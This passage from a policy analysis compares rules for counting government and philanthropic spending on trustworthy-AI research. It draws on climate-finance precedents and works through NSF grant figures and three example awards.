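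*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from UK AISI, has no equivalent of NSF's clause. To be in scope, a proposal should help prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them, or help design systems that don't attempt them. Reviewers then judge whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it.

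A plan to raise accuracy on standard tasks would have trouble passing the relevance test, so the guidance probably excludes much of what NSF excluded. But it has no test for how much a relevant method would also advance capabilities. Early research on RLHF could have met the second aim despite the dispute over how much it sped up the industry. The programme is also open to work that NSF ruled out. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told applicants who asked that software and hardware security and data privacy qualify if they are linked to AI safety and security risks.

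The rules of UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, come closer to the economic argument for a discount. The fund's *Grants* page asks for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the funding. However, the second condition concerns the particular project, so meeting it doesn't show that the safety gain was additional. A university team may have no other source of money for a method even though companies are about to solve the same problem in another way.

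Philanthropic funders draw similar boundaries. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) excludes generic capability evaluations that lack a clear link to safety, and jailbreak discovery that is unconnected to the basic science of robustness. It also excludes projects devoted exclusively to interpretability, but only because a separate programme at the foundation funds them, so an excluded topic may still be safety research. The list of exclusions doesn't mention safety gains that come from better general performance.

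### Reporting the capability-linked part separately

The two-line rule starts from a full total, which can come from agency labels or from reading the proposals. The analyst then marks each grant as capability-linked or not and states the evidence. A benchmark correlation puts $2 million of the five invented grants on the second line. A fixed-model test would probably put only the photographs project there, for $1 million. Some grants will have no evidence of either kind, and marking them "unknown" is more honest than assuming they had no effect on capabilities.

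This rule preserves the record of what the agency spent. Readers who would give capability-linked research half credit, or none, can calculate their own totals. They could not recover the original amounts from a single discounted total.

Two-line reporting usually goes wrong when people misread it. They may assume the second line is money that an agency wrongly called safety spending, although it can include excellent safety research. The first line is also only as accurate as the rule for what it includes. If an agency labels ordinary accuracy research as trustworthy AI, putting that research on a separate line warns readers about it but leaves the headline figure too high.

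### Partial counting in climate finance

Governments have long faced a similar problem with foreign aid. A water project may also help a country adapt to climate change, and donors must decide how much of it to report as climate finance. Most members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of aid donors, start with the Rio markers, which classify an environmental aim as a project's principal objective, a significant objective or not targeted. Many then multiply the project's value by the coefficient for its category.

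The markers resemble the stated-route rule. According to the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for reporting officials, the score should follow a project's stated purpose rather than primarily its outcomes or possible positive side effects. A project can have more than one principal objective, so serving a second aim doesn't by itself lower the score. The handbook also describes marker data as descriptive, not quantitative, so donors added the coefficients themselves.

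The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) shows that those coefficients differ widely. Of the 30 members that answered, 20 mainly used fixed coefficients. All of these except Switzerland, which used 85%, counted projects with a principal climate objective at 100%. For a significant objective, most used between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia counted the full amount. A $1 million project with a significant climate objective would therefore add $300,000 to Canada's total, $500,000 to Germany's and $1 million to Poland's.

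Assessing projects one at a time can give lower figures than applying a flat share. France's development agency estimates a climate share for each project, and its most common shares for projects with a significant objective are 22% for adaptation and 23% for cutting emissions. Other French agencies apply a flat 40%. For a few large programmes, the Netherlands replaced its usual 40% with shares of 1% to 27%, but it may have picked those programmes because 40% looked too high for them, so they are weak evidence about the average project. The UK estimates the climate finance in each component of a programme. An analyst of AI research funding could do the same when only one part of a large grant concerns safety.

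Climate finance is a precedent for partial counting, but not for a discount based on capability correlations. Donors count a smaller share of a project's funding when climate is only a secondary aim. They do not lower the share for the project's other benefits, or for the possibility that its climate benefit would have happened anyway. The closest equivalent for AI would be to count a grant in full if safety is its main aim and in part if safety is a secondary one, a distinction the Federation of American Scientists already draws. The size of the partial share would still be set by convention, as it is for aid.

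### Relabelling and benchmark choice

Each rule rewards a different kind of manipulation. Under the label rule, an applicant can qualify by adding the word "trustworthy", and an agency can raise its total by widening the category. Ren and colleagues give no figures to support their warning about relabelled grant applications, but experience with climate spending suggests unchecked labels can be badly wrong.

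In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-examined all 5,200 aid projects that donors had marked as related to climate adaptation for 2012. They concluded that, without independent quality control, the marker data were almost entirely unreliable. The EU used an adapted version of the markers for its own budget and reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014 to 2020. The European Court of Auditors estimated that this figure was at least €72 billion too high, a third of the reported total, according to a summary on Climate-ADAPT, an EU information site.

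The errors need not be deliberate. Officials may read a vague definition generously, and a new assessment method can change a total even if the projects stay the same. Science|Business, a research news outlet, reports that the EU's figure for climate research rose by 41% in one year after the European Commission added its own assessment of projects on topics that researchers had proposed. According to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, a sudden jump in the share of marked aid projects within a sector suggests new reporting habits. Donors may also have changed what they fund, so an analyst who sees trustworthy-AI spending double in a year should consider both explanations.

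The threshold and weighting rules give teams an incentive to choose benchmarks that correlate less with capabilities. Suppose the calibration team in the table reports root mean squared calibration error, which has a correlation of 20.1%, instead of the Brier score. Its grant rises from about $90,000 to $960,000 under the weighting rule, and from nothing to $1 million under the threshold rule, although the research is the same. Ren and colleagues recommend this switch, so it cannot simply be called cheating. Similarly, a team working on bias would keep 41% of its grant if it used the disambiguated questions in BBQ and all of it if it used the ambiguous ones.

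An unreliable benchmark can raise a grant's weight even more. If the true correlation is 0.80 but the safety test ranks models inconsistently, with a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation falls to about 0.57 and the grant counts at 68% instead of 36%. The weight also depends on which models are tested. A grant tied to R-Judge specificity would count at 28% with the first nine models in the audit by Wang and colleagues and at 97% with all twenty.

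Critics who want a small total can make the opposite choices. An analyst can limit this on both sides by fixing the benchmarks, scoring methods and models before looking at the grants. The analyst can also report a range. For the five invented grants, the weighting rule gives $3.13 million with the Brier score and $4.00 million with calibration error. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the total depends on the scoring method.

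Applicants can game the stated-route rule by changing how they describe their projects. In the OECD handbook's health care example, a project to help a health system cope with more disease caused by climate change qualifies for the adaptation marker, but a project to improve treatment of the same diseases, with no reference to climate change, does not. The distinction is sensible, but a skilled applicant could make the second project qualify by adding a few sentences about climate change. An AI researcher could likewise present a project to improve general accuracy as a way to prevent dangerous errors.

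NSF's validation section makes this harder because applicants must plan experiments to support the safety claim. Grantees must also submit a public project outcomes report within 120 days of the end of the grant, which an analyst can compare with the original abstract. If the researchers promised fewer collisions in the abstract but report only higher accuracy, the grant's stated route is worth re-examining. This check is limited because researchers write the reports themselves and NSF posts them as submitted.

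Under the two-line rule, there is less to gain from reclassifying a grant, because moving it from one line to the other leaves the total unchanged. A ministry can still quote only the first line in a press release, and its critics can quote only the second. Warnings attached to a number are easy to lose, as Google DeepMind's use of the disambiguated BBQ questions showed. An analyst who uses two lines should therefore put both amounts in the same sentence, for example "$5 million, including $2 million for research linked to general capabilities".

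## The rules applied to US National Science Foundation grants

Applying these rules to a funder requires knowing how much it spends on AI and what share goes to each kind of trustworthy-AI research. NSF publishes its award abstracts but had not published an overview of its spending on trustworthy AI, so the Federation of American Scientists estimated the shares by reading a sample of the abstracts.

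### How the Federation sorted the grants

The Federation studied NSF's Computer and Information Science and Engineering directorate (CISE), the agency's main funder of AI research. For each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, it searched the directorate's awards for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". It chose broad terms to miss as little as possible, and the search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them unrelated to AI. The Federation drew 100 at random from each year, read their titles and abstracts, and assigned each grant a primary aim and, in some cases, a secondary or tertiary one.

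Four of the categories counted as trustworthy AI:

- Interpretability covered methods for understanding how models reach decisions, and ways of training models that are easier to understand.
- Robustness and safety covered reliability in unfamiliar conditions and under attack, as well as work on identifying risks and failures.
- Fairness covered work to make models themselves less biased. A plan to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups did not qualify.
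- Privacy covered work such as algorithms that learn the desired behaviour without using private data.

The Federation put a grant under capabilities if it mainly aimed to make AI systems better at some task, or if it paid for a general resource such as a university computing cluster. A grant that used existing AI methods in another field, such as climatology, counted as an application. The Federation removed grants that were not about AI.

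When grants are classified by primary aim, robustness received about 6% of the AI funding each year, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy research's share grew a lot, but the study reports the increase inconsistently. The summary gives a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, while the body gives a rise from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. The overall share was 10 to 15% a year, with no clear trend.

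The Federation warns that these estimates are neither exact nor conclusive. They depend on judgment calls, and an abstract may leave out aims that appear in the full application.

Sampling adds more uncertainty. Suppose all 500 grants had been for AI and the same size. A share of 2% would then represent ten grants, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. A share of 6% would represent 30 grants, with an interval of about 4.2% to 8.4%. The real margins must be wider, since many of the 500 were not AI grants and a few large awards can change a share of the money.

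The figures are also old. The last grants in the sample date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A portfolio of $120 million

The Federation put NSF's total spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year. Multiplying that by the shares, with 5% for privacy, gives an illustrative portfolio of $120 million. The last two columns show the lowest and highest amounts under the weighting rule. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

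| Research | Share of AI money | Amount | Weighting, lowest | Weighting, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6% | 48 | 2.0 | 48 |
| Interpretability | 2% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Fairness | 2% | 16 | 6.6 | 16 |
| Privacy | 5% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 15% | 120 | 64.6 | 120 |

The lowest figure for robustness uses ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs, to represent the whole category. Its correlation of 97.9% gives 48 × (1 − 0.979²), or $2.0 million. The highest figure uses gradient attacks, whose correlation is negative, so all $48 million counts. For fairness, the figure is $6.6 million using BBQ's disambiguated questions, which have a correlation of 76.8%, and the full $16 million using its ambiguous questions, whose correlation is negative.

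The choice of robustness benchmark therefore changes the total by $46 million, more than the portfolio contains for interpretability and fairness together. Neither extreme is realistic, because the Federation's category includes both natural shifts and deliberate attacks. If the money were split equally between them, the rule would count $25 million. AdvGLUE, the language test with altered text, gives a similar figure of $27 million. The similarity doesn't make either figure a good estimate, because nobody has measured how the robustness money is divided, and a project doesn't have to use any of these benchmarks.

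Interpretability and privacy count in full only because Ren and colleagues published no correlations for them. They make up $56 million, nearly half of the portfolio. An analyst who left out all research without a correlation would count between $8.6 million and $64 million. The treatment of missing data therefore affects the total about as much as the correlations do.

The negative correlations that Desai and colleagues found for privacy don't clearly fill the gap or justify counting the money in full. One of their two tests involves asking language models for people's email addresses. An algorithm that learns without private data addresses a different problem, so the correlation from that test is poor evidence about it.

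Some grants also fit more than one category. According to NSF, a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems project at UCLA and the University of Illinois would test the safety of AI programs and help prevent bias and discrimination. The weighting rule would count about 4% of the project's value if an analyst classified it as robustness research and used ImageNet-A, but all of its value if the analyst classified it as fairness research and used the ambiguous BBQ questions.

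### Results under the other rules

| Rule | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Label, using only NSF's dedicated programmes | About $20 million |
| Label, using the Federation's categories | $120 million |
| Threshold of 40% | $56 million to $120 million |
| Weighting | $65 million to $120 million |
| Stated route to safety | Requires reading the proposals |
| Two lines | $120 million, including up to $64 million linked to capabilities |

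The label rule gives two answers here that differ by a factor of six, although it is meant to give everyone the same answer. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that NSF spent around $20 million a year on programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, such as Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. Most of the $120 million went to projects that the Federation itself classified as trustworthy AI but that other programmes funded.

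The threshold rule has an even wider range than weighting because it drops a research line entirely. Its lowest figure, $56 million, is only the interpretability and privacy money, which the rule cannot exclude because there are no correlations for it. Under the two-line rule, the analyst would have to mark that $56 million as unknown for the same reason, and the second line could be anything from zero to $64 million.

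The category totals do not give a figure for the stated-route rule. It would probably be closer to $120 million than to $56 million, because the Federation also sorted grants by their aims and had already put projects mainly about capabilities in a separate category. But a reader would still have to check the robustness grants. The Federation's example is a project on training data that leads a vision model to learn reliable patterns instead of misleading ones. Such a model may simply be better at recognising objects, and a reader can't tell from the category alone whether that is the main source of the safety gain.

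A climate-finance approach, which counts secondary aims in part, changes the total less than the correlation-based rules, which can halve it. The middle of the Federation's range, 12.5%, gives $100 million for projects mainly about trustworthy AI. The 18% that includes partial aims gives $144 million, so secondary and tertiary aims account for about $44 million. Counting that $44 million at 30 to 50%, as most aid donors do for climate, gives a total of $113 million to $122 million, so the choice of percentage within that range makes little difference.

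### Uncertainty about the budget

All of these totals apply shares from one directorate to the budget of the whole agency, which could make them inaccurate. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2026, NSF planned to spend $636 million on AI in fiscal year 2024. CISE had $342 million of this, just over half. The engineering directorate had $78 million, and the directorates for mathematical and physical sciences and for technology partnerships had a little over $70 million each.

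If 15% of the CISE money went to trustworthy AI and the other directorates funded none, the total for 2024 would be $51 million. The weighting rule would then count between $28 million and $51 million. Assuming that the other directorates funded none is extreme, especially for engineering, but the Federation's sample doesn't show what the right share would be. NSF's AI total also includes education and computing infrastructure, which may contain less safety research than ordinary research grants.

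Official sources give different totals for NSF's AI spending. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) reports each agency's spending on AI research and the AI-related part of its spending in areas such as robotics and cybersecurity. The table compares the sum of these two amounts for NSF with the agency's own figures. The agency's figures for 2025 and 2027 come from its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

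| Fiscal year | NSF's own figure | Council's figure for NSF | 15% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $636 million | $825 million | $95 million, $124 million |
| 2025 | $965 million | $890 million | $145 million, $134 million |
| 2026, requested | $655 million | $517 million | $98 million, $78 million |
| 2027, requested | $655 million | – | $98 million |

The Council's figure is higher for 2024 and lower for 2025 and 2026, so a broader definition alone doesn't explain the difference. NSF warns that its AI figures may overlap with those for other topics. The choice of source changes the 2024 estimate by $29 million, about as much as removing all the interpretability and fairness research from the $120 million portfolio.

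The requests for 2026 and 2027 are also a poor guide to what NSF will spend. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the whole agency, and Congress provided $8.75 billion.

These budgets don't provide updated figures for the Federation's shares. The NSF chapter for 2026 divides AI money by directorate, not by aim. It lists explainability and robustness among the research topics NSF will support, but it doesn't mention fairness or privacy. The list may not be complete, and researchers can still propose work on either topic. But the omission is a good reason not to assume that fairness still gets 2% and privacy 5%.

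The Federation's study would be fairly easy to repeat with recent grants. NSF's *Award Search Overview* states that anyone can export up to 3,000 search results at once or download every award from a fiscal year, and that the abstracts are in the public domain. But the search terms may need to change. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, the agency is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of September 2026. If the term spreads to award abstracts, searching only for the old keywords could miss grants and make AI funding appear to fall.

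### Three awards

For an individual award, an analyst can ask what failure the project would prevent, whether its method changes the model, and which benchmark, if any, measures success. Three recent awards show how fully an analyst can answer these questions from the public record.

#### Checking the safety of self-driving systems

Augusta University and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln were partners on *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Augusta's part of the award was $270,913 and ran from December 2023 to November 2026.

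These failures are accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The researchers planned to develop a formal language for stating safety requirements that involve time and uncertainty, and then tools to check whether a system meets them. The tools would give a yes-or-no answer and a numerical measure of safety, and the researchers would test them on small autonomous vehicles and in a simulator.

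This grant counts in full under both the label rule and the stated-route rule. Checking a car's software does not make the car drive better, although engineers may use the results to improve it. According to the abstract, the work should make systems more adaptable. That sounds like a gain in capability, but the planned methods are for specifying and verifying safety, not for training a more adaptable system.

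An analyst can't apply the correlation-based rules to this grant because its abstract mentions a test vehicle but no standard benchmark. The grant counts as $270,913 if the analyst includes unmeasured research and as zero otherwise. Some of that money may have come from Open Philanthropy, which the abstract lists as NSF's partner.

#### Robustness to attacks

Xiaorui Liu of North Carolina State University received an award from CAREER, NSF's programme for early-career faculty, for "Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World". The abstract gives the example of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

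According to the NSF abstract, the project aims to help defences keep working when the data change, develop learning algorithms that resist several kinds of attack at once, and find ways to certify robustness in changing environments. The researchers plan to evaluate the results on public datasets and real applications.

The first aim is to preserve resistance to attacks when the data shift, so gradient attacks are a better match for it than ImageNet-A, which contains no attacks. With gradient attacks as the benchmark, the weighting rule counts the whole estimated total of $599,991. An analyst who sorts by keyword could easily choose ImageNet-A because the aim mentions distribution shifts, and the rule would then count only about $25,000.

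The stated-route rule also counts the award in full, because a car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous. The award would not count if the analyst adopted the exclusion of adversarial research from NSF's 2023 call. Under the two-line rule, the analyst should mark the effect on capabilities as unknown until the team publishes a comparison with an undefended model. Earlier results suggest that training against attacks is more likely to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs than to raise it, although AdvProp raised it.

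The amount to count also depends on whether the total measures estimated awards or obligated funds. The award runs from July 2025 to June 2030, and NSF had obligated $331,063 by June 2026, about 55% of the estimated total. Mixing estimated totals for some grants with obligated funds for others would introduce an error as large as many of the proposed discounts.

#### Vision systems in changing conditions

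A $412,579 award to Judy Hoffman at the University of California, Irvine, is harder to classify. According to NSF, it will fund algorithms that let vision systems work in more domains over time. The project will also create a benchmark for measuring how well visual recognition models perform when domains change.

The Federation's definition of robustness includes reliability under such shifts, so the label rule counts this award in full. The weighting rule counts only about $17,000 if ImageNet-A is used as a stand-in, which is plausible. But the project will create its own benchmark, and nobody can calculate that benchmark's correlation with general capabilities until the researchers have built it and tested a range of models. It might resemble the tumour-detection test, on which accuracy at familiar hospitals was a poor guide to accuracy at a new one.

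The stated-route rule gives different results for the two parts of the project. A benchmark that shows where vision systems fail can improve safety without making any model more capable. An algorithm that lets a system work in more places may prevent accidents, but it also makes the system more useful. An analyst could reasonably call its safety gain a by-product. The award record lists one amount for both parts, so the analyst cannot divide the money without the project's budget.

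If the researchers' later papers report accuracy on familiar and new domains, before and after applying the algorithm, an analyst can calculate its effective robustness. This is the gain in accuracy on new domains beyond what accuracy on familiar domains predicts.
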